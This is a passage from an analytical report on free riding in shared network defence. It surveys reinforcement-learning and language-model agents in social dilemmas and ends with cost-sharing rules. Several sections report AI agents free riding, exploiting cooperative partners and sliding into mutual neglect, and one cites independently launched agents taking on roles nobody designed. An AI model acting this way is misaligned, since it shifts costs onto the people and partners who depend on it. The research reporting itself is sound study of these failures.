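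Keeping the details secret makes it harder for attackers to use them, but also harder for a hospital or small company to decide which systems to replace first. Many will have to rely on official advice about how urgent the work is. Switching early protects an organisation less if its partners wait, because both ends of an encrypted connection have to support the new method. Helping organisations that cannot afford the change would therefore also protect the richer ones that communicate with them.

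## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning let others do the work?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can become a free rider without planning to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a reward. This differs from a bank that leaves repairs to a volunteer maintainer, which usually knows it is doing so. Researchers have studied free riding by trained agents mostly in simple video games, where they set the rewards and can record which agents do the work.

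### The orchard and the river

In the game Clean Up, five agents move around a grid that contains an orchard and a river. Waste collects in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Each agent earns 1 point for every apple it picks and nothing for cleaning the river. Every game starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so at least one agent has to leave the orchard and clean before any agent can score.

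Suppose an agent can spend ten steps cleaning, which makes five more apples grow for the five agents to share equally, or spend them in the orchard, which earns it two apples. If it cleans, it gets one apple instead of two, but the group gets three more.

The agents learn to let others do the work by trial and error. Early in training they act almost at random, so some clean by accident and apples appear. Agents that happen to be in the orchard are rewarded for collecting them, and training makes them more likely to go there again. The cleaner may get an apple too, but only much later, after many other actions, so training barely connects the apple with the cleaning. Each agent gradually cleans less, and if they all stop, the apples run out. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) found that agents rewarded only for their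 own apples failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

Clean Up is a sequential social dilemma, a type of game defined in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). A member of the public goods game cooperates by making a single choice, but cooperation in a sequential dilemma takes hundreds of steps, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate while it learns whether to. To check that a game qualifies, researchers sort trained agents into cooperators and defectors, let them play each other and compare their average scores. Hughes and colleagues did this for Clean Up by removing some agents' ability to clean. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for a newer, faster set of games.

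Leibo and colleagues tested pairs of agents in two games. In Gathering, the agents pick apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Firing earns nothing directly, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. They hunted together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger.

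Gathering and Wolfpack can have the same payoff structure, yet larger neural networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Joint defence probably resembles Wolfpack, since coordinating a response is harder than doing nothing. More capable agents might therefore be better at defending together, but also at predicting when a neighbour will do the work for them.

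### Guilt and envy

People in laboratory games often give up money to avoid unequal results. Hughes and colleagues built this tendency into their agents by training them on

own reward − *α* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *β* × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

They compare the *α* term to envy and the *β* term to guilt. Each agent could see a running total of every other agent's recent rewards.

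Suppose four agents have each picked 10 apples recently, while the fifth has been cleaning and has none. Each picker is 10 ahead of one agent and level with the other three, an average lead of 2.5. At *β* = 0.05, one of the values that worked best, guilt lowers each picker's reward by 0.125 points per step. If the gap lasts for eight steps, the total penalty equals the value of one apple.

Guilt worked well in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total score was high. The other three were not necessarily free riding, since the best plan may well have some agents clean while the rest pick apples. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt penalty, which suggests that guilt works partly by giving agents an immediate reason to do something whose real reward comes much later.

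Envy did not help in Clean Up, even though agents could fine one another. A fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from the agent that received it. Fines can teach an agent to stop doing something, but not that cleaning is worthwhile. Envy was more useful in a second game, Harvest, where agents have to leave enough apples for the crop to grow back. One envious agent out of five could get the others to take fewer apples by fining them, although the group lost many points to fines. Watching a network is more like cleaning than like leaving apples alone, so fining idle agents may work less well than rewarding useful work.

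Guilt would be difficult to use among rival firms. An agent would need to know how well the other firms were doing, and those firms may not want to disclose that. Hughes and colleagues also found that most of the group had to be guilty for cooperation to last, because selfish agents exploit guilty ones. A firm would therefore have little reason to build guilt into its own agent unless the others did the same.

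### Lazy agents

A designer can remove the conflict of interest in Clean Up by giving all five agents the group's total score, but agents trained this way may become lazy. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) reports that this happened when a single learner controlled two agents. After one agent had learned something useful, the other got in its way when trying new actions and lowered the team's score, so it learned to do nothing. The paper compares this to a football team whose weaker player stops shooting because its shots usually waste a chance.

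An agent can also learn to be idle because it is rewarded for its teammates' work. If it happens to be standing still when a teammate scores, training makes it more likely to stand still again. This problem gets worse as the team grows. If the agents' results vary independently and by the same amount, the shared score of a team of five has five times the variance of one agent's results, so it takes about five times as many attempts to detect the effect of one agent's effort. In a team of a hundred, it takes about a hundred times as many.

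To remedy this laziness, Sunehag and colleagues train the agents to split the team's expected score into one part per agent, each based only on what that agent observes. The environment still gives a single team reward, and the agents learn the split from experience. Across seven two-agent tasks, this method did much better than learning directly from the team reward. But in the hardest version of a task where agents fetch objects through a narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared the same network weights.

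This kind of laziness is a failure of credit assignment, so a better training method can fix it. But a selfish agent in Clean Up would lower its own score by cleaning more than its share of the apples justifies, and with more accurate credit it would only learn this faster. An experimenter can tell the two apart by replacing an idle agent's behaviour with useful work and measuring the reward that agent was trained on. The agent was lazy if the reward rises, and had a conflict of interest with the group if it falls.

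Laziness can also come from a flaw in the training formula. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* studied two language-model agents that take turns solving maths problems, one planning and the other calculating. After training, the second agent often just copied or summarised the plan, or left its turn blank, and accuracy on a standard test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. The formula divided the learning signal by the number of turns, so when two solutions earned the same final reward, each turn of a two-turn solution could get twice the weight of a turn in a four-turn one. Blank replies made solutions shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it.

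### Training agents to expect less from their partners

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce free riding by making agents wary of their partners. In its games, every player receives the same shared reward, minus a penalty for its own effort. A player that is averse to strategic risk acts as if an adversary could change its partner's behaviour to hurt the player. The adversary is penalised for straying far from what the partner really does, and this penalty shrinks as the risk aversion *τ* rises.

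One of their examples is a volunteer's dilemma for two. Both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. Suppose a player's partner works 95% of the time. Working is worth 0.6 to the player whatever the partner does. From the paper's definition, the value of idling is

−(1/*τ*) × ln(0.95*e*^−*τ* + 0.05)

| Risk aversion *τ* | Value of idling | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
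| Close to 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An ordinary player idles and lets its partner do the work, while a player with a risk aversion of 5 or more works too. This happens only if the partner sometimes fails, because the imagined adversary can only exaggerate a chance of failure that already exists. If the partner always worked, idling would be worth 1 at any level of risk aversion. Qu and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that all players act partly at random.

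Their theorem covers symmetric games with two players and a finite number of actions. It measures free riding by the difference between the two players' expected costs. If the risk aversion *τ* is greater than *C*/*δ*², where *C* is a constant that depends on the game, this difference is at most *δ* in every equilibrium. Guaranteeing a limit half as large therefore takes four times the risk aversion.

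This measure can be misleading, because equal effort is not always best. In the example above, the two players get a total of 1.6 if one works and only 1.2 if both do. The total is also higher with only one player working in any other best-shot defence. The measure also shows no free riding when both players do equally little.

Another of their examples resembles a total-effort defence, and there wariness can correct free riding as this report defines it. Two robots push an object towards a target 1 unit away. Each loses half the square of the remaining distance, plus half the square of its own push. With the randomness in their behaviour set to 1, each robot's average push is 1/(3 − *τ*/2). Leaving out a constant loss from that randomness, the scores are:

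| Risk aversion *τ* | Each robot's average push | Each robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.100 |
| Close to 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 |

The best push for the pair is 0.40, so without risk aversion both robots free ride slightly. Setting risk aversion to 1 corrects this exactly, but a value close to 2 leaves both robots worse off than having none. A designer would therefore have to know the costs fairly well to choose the right level.

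Making only one agent this cautious would not benefit that agent. If one robot pushed 0.40 and the other acted in its own interest, the second would push only 0.30. The first robot's score would fall to −0.125, and the second's would rise to −0.090. Firms with separate agents would face the same dilemma in choosing how to train them as the agents face in choosing how hard to work.

Qu and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method, in which each agent practises with an adversary that imitates the agent's partner but tries to lower the agent's score. They compared it with a standard method in a simulated kitchen. The team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, while each agent lost 0.2 for every move it made and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs of the standard method, one agent avoided moving and left the work to the other. When two agents that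 had learned to avoid moving were paired, they did badly. Under the new method, with enough risk aversion, both agents worked, scored higher and did well with partners they had not met in training.

This is good evidence about free riding because each agent's moves lowered its own reward. The other tests are better evidence of how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In a game of tag, two chasers shared a point for each catch, so a chaser that hung back was probably lazy rather than selfish. The cautious chasers did slightly worse in training but much better with new partners and against a new runner. Cautious warehouse robots trained in teams of four kept delivering goods in teams of ten, where the standard robots collided more. Pairs of language models trained to debate maths problems also improved, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points.

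### Contesting a free rider

Agents trained to be fair are easy to exploit, because they give way to whoever has the least and a selfish agent can take what they give up. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies this in a game where six agents each choose whether to claim one unit of a resource at every step. If only one agent claims it, that agent gets the whole unit. If several claim it, part of the unit is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

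Suppose half the unit is wasted when agents contest it. If a free rider claims the unit and everyone else gives way, the free rider gets 1. If one other agent also claims it, each gets 0.25. The challenger gains 0.25 and the free rider loses 0.75, so the challenger is better off contesting whenever some of the unit survives. But if the agents contest every unit when there is no free rider, they waste half of the total without any benefit.

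Savcı therefore trained agents to estimate the number of free riders from how much each agent has collected and how often it has claimed. During training, they faced a growing pool of selfish opponents, each trained to exploit an earlier version of the team. With no free riders present, the agents took turns and kept 99% to 100% of the resource. Agents that always contested kept 10% when contesting wasted nine-tenths of a unit.

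Without any defence, one free rider would take everything the team received, compared with a fair share of 17%. The trained agents' success depended on what kind of free rider they met:

| Part of a contested unit that is wasted | Share taken by a free rider that adapts | Share taken by one that always claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 29% |
| 70% | 25% | 38% |
| 90% | 20% | 66% |

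The adaptive free rider learned that the others would contest its claims. When contesting a unit wasted 50% or 90% of it, the free rider claimed almost nothing until the last quarter of the game, when the others had little time left to respond. A free rider that always claims cannot be deterred, and contesting it earns the others very little when most of the unit is wasted. A single free rider is also harder to spot in a large team. In teams of 48 with 90% waste, the others hardly responded for about the first 30 of 100 steps.

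The method fits only some of the problems in a defensive coalition. If the five firms share a pool of analysts, and one firm's agent keeps claiming the analysts' time for trivial alerts, the others can claim some of it back. But if an agent stops watching the network, the others have nothing comparable to claim. They could stop watching too, but they would only lose protection. Savcı's agents were badly exploited in a version of the game where the challenger gained nothing by contesting, so the method is unlikely to protect a public good on its own.

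### Teams that defend computer networks

The most direct test would use learning agents that defend a network together, and most recent work with such agents uses *CAGE Challenge 4*, a simulation with five defenders. Its rules, published by TTCP, a defence research programme of five English-speaking countries, give one agent the headquarters' three zones and each of the other four a single zone. The whole team loses points when users cannot work or when an attacker disrupts a service. Later work has changed how the agents learn, but they still share the losses. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), each agent learns a separate policy for its part of the network. These agents came fifth in the competition, the highest place for an entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*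 (2025) puts language models in the same simulation, where the defenders again lose points when users cannot reach what they need.

The agents in these teams share one reward, so they could not have engaged in self-interested free riding. Their cooperation is therefore no evidence that agents with separate owners would cooperate. The agents could still have become lazy, but Singh and colleagues reduced that risk by giving each agent its own critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, and limiting the critic's input to that agent's zones.

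Researchers could create a conflict of interest by penalizing each agent only for losses in its own zones and for its own repairs. Under the existing rules, this conflict could arise between Restricted Zone A and Operational Zone A. Before the missions start, the operational zone is supposed to exchange traffic only with the restricted zone, so an attacker from elsewhere in the network would normally pass through the restricted zone first. During the first mission, the penalty for a disruption is 10 points in the operational zone but only 3 in the restricted one. Suppose an infected machine left in the restricted zone would lose that zone 0.5 points on average and the operational zone 4, while the penalty for restoring the machine is 1. With a shared reward, the restricted zone's agent would restore the machine because the team would save a net 3.5 points. With separate rewards, restoring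 it would lose that agent a net 0.5 points, so it would leave the infection to its neighbour.

Such an experiment would need to measure effort carefully. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator ignores an order sent to an agent that is still busy, but deducts a point from the team if the order was to restore a machine. Counting orders would therefore credit agents with work they never did, and the score alone could make a busy team look like a poor one. Deductions for restoring machines made up 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two trained teams that researchers usually use for comparison. Chance also affects scores, since two identical teams differed by as much as 14.9 points on the same set of 100 games. An experimenter should count completed repairs in each zone and repeat both the training and the tests several times before attributing a difference to free riding.

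## Do language-model agents free ride?

An agent in Clean Up learns through long trial and error to leave cleaning the river to others. A language model can free ride in its first round, because it can read the rules and work out that keeping its tokens earns it more than sharing them. Whether it free rides depends on the model, the goal in its prompt, and whether it expects to meet the same partners again.

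### The 2025 experiment

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports an experiment in which seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put them into a shared pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so an agent got back about 0.23 of a token for each one it put in.

Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The other group allowed neither. The agents could not talk, and the researchers shuffled their names every round, so none could build a reputation. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

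| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
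| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other four models. The researchers concluded that better reasoning does not lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

The researchers used a lenient threshold, counting an agent as a free rider only if it gave 5 tokens or fewer. Each token contributed earns the group a net 0.6, so an agent trying to maximize the group's total would give all 20. By that standard, GPT-4o's agents were also free riding, though much less than o1-mini's.

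The game copies a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and about 93% ended up in the group with sanctions. Llama matched those figures but relied less on punishment to enforce cooperation. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model gave more than 0.88 and GPT-4o gave almost no punishments. Rewards and punishments cost the giver the same, so the models did not save tokens by favoring rewards.

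A reward only moves a token from one member to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens. This may be why Llama's agents earned slightly less than GPT-4o's (46.8 tokens a round versus 48.1) despite contributing more. The o3-mini agents on high effort had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model. They earned 37 tokens a round, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

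The researchers also asked the agents to explain their choices. Free riding came up in 28% of the explanations that o1-mini gave for its contributions and in 0.1% of those from the four models without extended reasoning. Such explanations do not prove what caused a choice, but they make it less likely that the agents were simply confused. The o3-mini agents on low and medium effort seem to have had no strategy, since they kept giving about half their tokens whatever the others did.

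To check these results, the researchers changed the rules and wording for Llama and o1-mini. Llama kept contributing and o1-mini kept free riding. But when the prompt described the game as a community project, the share of o1-mini's contributions that were very low fell from 69% to 46%. The researchers regard this drop as minor, but it is large for a single run, and one run is too little evidence to conclude that wording is unimportant.

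### Do reasoning models still contribute less?

All of those models date from early 2025 or before. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and GPT-4o in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. In a single round, the newer models almost always refused to cooperate, including Qwen3-30B and a version of Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. Models without reasoning had stopped cooperating too, which closed the gap between them and reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models partly on text that reasoning models wrote.

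The instructions are probably another cause. In the 2025 experiment, which set no goal and lasted 15 rounds, GPT-4o never gave 5 tokens or fewer. When Tewolde and colleagues told a slightly earlier version of the same model to maximise its points in a single round, it free rode about 80% of the time.

The prospect of meeting again restored much of the cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues gave each game an 80% chance of continuing after every round and showed the agents the last three rounds. On a scale where 0% is what agents earn when nobody cooperates and 100% is what they earn when everybody does, average earnings across the four dilemmas rose from 7% to 59%. Even a selfish agent has reason to contribute if its partners will stop contributing once it stops.

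When cooperation benefits an agent in this way, reasoning may help the agent see it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where agents could gossip about one another, those that reasoned better cooperated more in line with their incentives, while chat models often cooperated even when it did not serve them. van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated an earlier experiment on managing a shared resource and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

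The 2025 result therefore does not hold for reasoning models in general. A model that reasons well seems more likely to find the selfish choice. In a single round that choice is to free ride, but it may be to contribute when partners can retaliate. If so, the rules under which their agents interact would matter more to the five firms on the shared network than whether those agents use reasoning models. However, experiments with longer games complicate this explanation.

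### When agents remember more

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had two or three copies of an open-weight model play together for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, and their instructions were to aim for long-term rewards. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In the public goods game, the agents contributed in the following share of rounds:

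| Model | No past rounds visible | 2 visible | 80 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 5% |

When agents could see no past rounds, most models contributed almost nothing. Such agents cannot retaliate, so their partners have little to lose by free riding. Contributions rose when agents could see two past rounds, but five of the seven models contributed much less with 80 visible rounds than with two. Across all four games in the study, a longer record reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

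Liu and colleagues suggest that a single lapse sets off retaliation, which stays in the record for many rounds and discourages everyone from cooperating. To test this, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in another game with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered even though the prompt was as long as before, so the content of the record mattered more than its length. This also makes the agents' behaviour look less like a defect, since an agent that has watched its partners free ride for 80 rounds has good reason to hold back.

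Reasoning made the problem worse, which is harder to explain. When the researchers stopped asking agents to write out their reasoning, cooperation generally fell less as the record grew. In the game where this made the most difference, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in only 6.9% of rounds with it. Reasoning did not lead these agents to their best choice, because with a 99% chance of another round, lasting cooperation would have earned them a higher payoff.

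Many of the same researchers then asked when in training models develop this sensitivity to long records. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open-weight models at three stages of training. Extending the visible record from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models that had only learned to predict text, by 8 points after training on example answers, and by 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

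The fully trained models also contributed less to the public good than the untrained models. They gave in 42% of decisions when each unit returned 0.8 to the giver, and in 31% when it returned 0.4. The untrained models gave in 60% and 57%. Their rates barely changed with the return and were not far from half, so they may reflect chance more than generosity. If so, the later training taught the models to understand the game as well as to contribute less.

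These results are a reason to show each agent on a shared network only a short record of its neighbours' recent work, so that an old outage does not lead to months of mutual neglect. But a short record also helps persistent free riders, because their history soon drops out of it.

### A shared threat

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game that, unlike public goods games, includes a danger. Six agents start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every agent contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the agents keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a probability that the agents know.

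An equal split costs each agent 20 units and leaves it with 20. If nobody pays and the risk is 10%, each agent keeps 36 units on average, so the group does better not to pay. If the risk is 90%, each agent that doesn't pay keeps only 4 on average, so the group does better to pay. At 50%, both choices leave each agent with 20 on average.

Huynh and colleagues tested five production models of a kind that companies might plausibly deploy in large numbers. Four paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero, as if the level made no difference. People had behaved differently in an earlier experiment with the same rules, where groups reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%. Four of the five models even paid when the risk was zero and there was nothing to prevent. Adding a sentence to the prompt that only the agent's own cash mattered changed this:

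| Model | Paid at zero risk, no goal stated | Paid at zero risk, selfish goal | Paid at 10% risk, selfish goal | Paid at 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk, which is best for both the agent and the group. Claude and Gemini made the opposite mistake from free riding at 10% risk by paying for a defence that was not worth its price, although a very cautious agent might do the same.

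A model may also behave as it does because it recognises the game. The 2025 prompt identified the game to agents as a public goods game, and the models' training data probably included a good deal about such games. Huynh and colleagues tested this by removing the game's name and words such as "disaster", which made little difference at zero risk. But a model might still recognise a well-known game from its rules. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma.

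*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes tracing the source of a cooperative habit by removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another. If the habit persists and the group never enforced it, it came from either the environment or the model's training. Huynh's agents could not sanction one another, and no environment would reward paying when the risk is zero, so their habit probably came from training. A coalition could maintain such a habit without spending anything, but an agent's owner could remove much of it with a one-sentence instruction.

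### Refusing to help and failing to help

Qwen3-235B looks like the worst free rider in Huynh's game. When six copies played together without a stated goal, they reached the target in only 2% of games, because nearly all of them contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last.

A selfish agent would have made the last payment whenever that payment decided the outcome. An agent that has paid its share for nine rounds has 22 units left. If the other five pay in the last round and the risk is 90%, paying the final 2 units leaves it with a certain 20. Withholding them gives it only a 10% chance of keeping its 22 units, which is worth 2.2 on average. Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so it was making a mistake rather than exploiting the others. The mistake still hurt them. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached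 the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Grok made the opposite mistake and kept contributing after the group was safe. The prompt did not show the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of the waste. Other models contributed less when they played alongside Grok. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units. Huynh and colleagues call this free riding, but five Grok agents usually contribute well over 120 units together, so a larger contribution from Luna would not have made the group any safer.

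Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to learn how it will play. When Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, the models mostly answered correctly but then contributed the same amount regardless. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose at random to "stay unpredictable" even when it understood which action was best, so some of its apparent cooperation may be accidental.

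Groups can also fail because of what agents know about one another. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 agents built on up to five model families. The agents had to elect a leader or agree on which members to exclude, and they all won or lost together. When they could see which family each agent belonged to, they split into camps, their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they generated 55% more text. Camps also formed when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours, so the labels mattered to the split rather than any real difference between the models.

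No agent in these games gained by doing less, so the games cannot show whether agents free ride more on partners from another family. But defenders make decisions similar to those in the games, such as who should respond to an intrusion or which compromised agent to cut off. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while a coordinator keeps a list of them. That is easy inside one company, but rival firms would first have to agree on someone they all trust to hold the list.

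### When a free rider joins the group

Copies of one model may cooperate well until a partner behaves differently. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran a public goods game with five agents, including a leader that could fine the others. They then replaced one ordinary member with a scripted agent that never contributed and offered the leader one point a round. In groups of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, total earnings fell by 15% to 19%.

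The fall was 20% to 26% when all the agents could see past contributions, payments and fines. The scripted agent's missing contribution accounted for less than half of this, and the rest came from the reactions of the other agents, which contributed less or lost more points to fines. Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost more when the record was public. As in the experiments on memory, agents that saw more free riding became less willing to contribute.

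Baltaji and Varshney also describe an experiment by Horibe and colleagues (2026), in which language-model agents failed to develop norms strong enough to sustain cooperation when free riders invaded. A coalition that tests its agents only with cooperative partners could therefore overestimate how well they will keep cooperating.

### From tokens to defence

Token games show fairly well whether a model will give up tokens when others can see its choice, but not whether it would do careless work when nobody can check. Players in these games usually see exactly what everyone gave, and a model that gives 20 tokens does no more work than one that gives none. Watching a network takes computing time, and an agent's neighbours may be unable to tell a careful inspection from a quick one.

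There is some evidence that agents share real work without instructions. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident, which the evaluator METR investigated, in which about 700 of some 1,200 independently launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board and took on roles nobody had designed. It is unclear how many of the other 500 were free riding, since they may have had no part in the task.

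Huynh's game also has a fixed target, so a shortfall of 2 units out of 120 can ruin everyone, whereas a network that loses 2% of its monitoring usually becomes only slightly less safe. A small gap is more dangerous if an attacker can predict it. If an agent always stops work at the end of a shift, as Qwen did in the last round, the attacker can wait until then.

The language models in CAGE Challenge 4 faced an outside attacker but shared one reward. Baltaji and Varshney's agents had separate rewards, but the hostile party belonged to their own group and followed a fixed script. Neither experiment shows how agents with separate interests would respond to an outside attacker.

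Separate owners would also give their agents different instructions. If one firm tells its agent to protect the whole network and another tells its agent to save money, that difference in instructions may matter more than which models the firms use. Most of these experiments give every agent the same instructions, so they cannot measure this effect.

Owners also choose which agents to keep. In Huynh's game, an agent that contributes less than the others in its group always has higher expected earnings than they do, even if its low contribution causes the catastrophe. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when agents copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six agents that all played together, the model that contributed least came to dominate. At a risk of 90%, the resulting populations would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were picked at random.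 In a population of 30 that mixed into different groups, copying instead favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share, whenever the risk was 50% or more.

If the five firms judge their agents by how little each spends on its own network, they are in the same position as the six. Comparing results across many networks would make it easier to see that when an agent spends little, its neighbours suffer more breaches, and often its owner does too.

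## How can the bill be divided, and can members be made to pay it?

Suppose a retailer, a clinic and a bank share a network but need different amounts of protection. The retailer needs a filter for malicious traffic, which costs 3. The clinic needs the filter and daytime monitoring, which together cost 6. The bank needs both of these and a response team on call at night, which together cost 12. If each bought its own protection, they would spend 21 in total. One shared system that meets the bank's needs would protect all three for 12, but they would still have to agree on how much each will pay.

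### Four ways to divide the cost

Suppose also that the retailer, the clinic and the bank have revenues of 60, 15 and 45, and value their protection at 5, 10 and 25.

| Rule | Retailer pays | Clinic pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each buys its own | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ability to pay | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Benefit received | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

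With equal shares, the retailer pays 4 for protection it could buy alone for 3, so it leaves. The clinic and the bank then pay 6 each, and the clinic is no better off than on its own.

Dividing the bill by ability to pay, as NATO's spending targets roughly do, makes the retailer leave even sooner, because it has the most money and the least need for the defence. The rule is more sensible in a weakest-link defence, where a poor member that cannot afford its share puts everyone at risk.

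If members pay in proportion to their benefit, each member in this example pays 30% of what its protection is worth to it. Members also tend to agree on how much to buy, as the allies did when they split the cost of NATO's pipelines. But this rule can give a member a reason to leave. If the retailer valued its filter at 20, it would owe about 4.4 and would do better to buy its own.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, bases each member's share on what that member adds to the cost. If the three members joined one at a time, each would pay for whatever the system had to add when it joined. That amount depends on the order of joining, so the rule averages each member's payment over all six possible orders.

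| Order of joining | Retailer adds | Clinic adds | Bank adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, clinic, bank | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Retailer, bank, clinic | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Clinic, retailer, bank | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Clinic, bank, retailer | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bank, retailer, clinic | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Bank, clinic, retailer | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

When each level of protection includes the lower ones, the members who use a level can simply split its added cost equally. All three members pay 1 each for the filter, the clinic and the bank pay 1.5 each for the monitoring, and the bank pays 6 for the night team. No member or pair of members then pays more than it would outside the coalition, so nobody has a reason to leave. The rule is much harder to apply when the levels don't build on each other this way, because ten members would have to estimate what protection would cost each of the 1,023 groups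 they could form.

The Shapley value doesn't account for income, so a poor clinic might still be unable to pay its 2.5. It also depends on members reporting their needs honestly. If the clinic claims to need only the filter, the coalition still buys the whole system for the bank, but the clinic's share falls to 1 and the bank's rises to 10. If the monitoring covers the entire network, the clinic saves 1.5 and loses no protection.

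The bank can do the same. If it claims to need nothing, the retailer and the clinic pay 6 for the filter and the monitoring, and the bank then adds its night team for 6, saving 2.5. In general, a member gains by hiding its need for anything that others would buy anyway.

Members may understate their need for monitoring to lower their share of the bill. The coalition can prevent this if it can switch off the monitoring for members that say they don't need it. Otherwise it can base the shares on facts that are hard to hide, such as how many machines a firm has connected, although these may be a poor guide to need.

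### Bidding for the work

Members can also divide the work instead of the money. In October 2026, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh tested an auction for this in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*. In their simulation, four defenders protect a region against two or four intruders, and a language model directs each defender and intruder. A defender can chase an intruder, guard a station or scout for unseen intruders. When a defender catches an intruder, both are out of the game.

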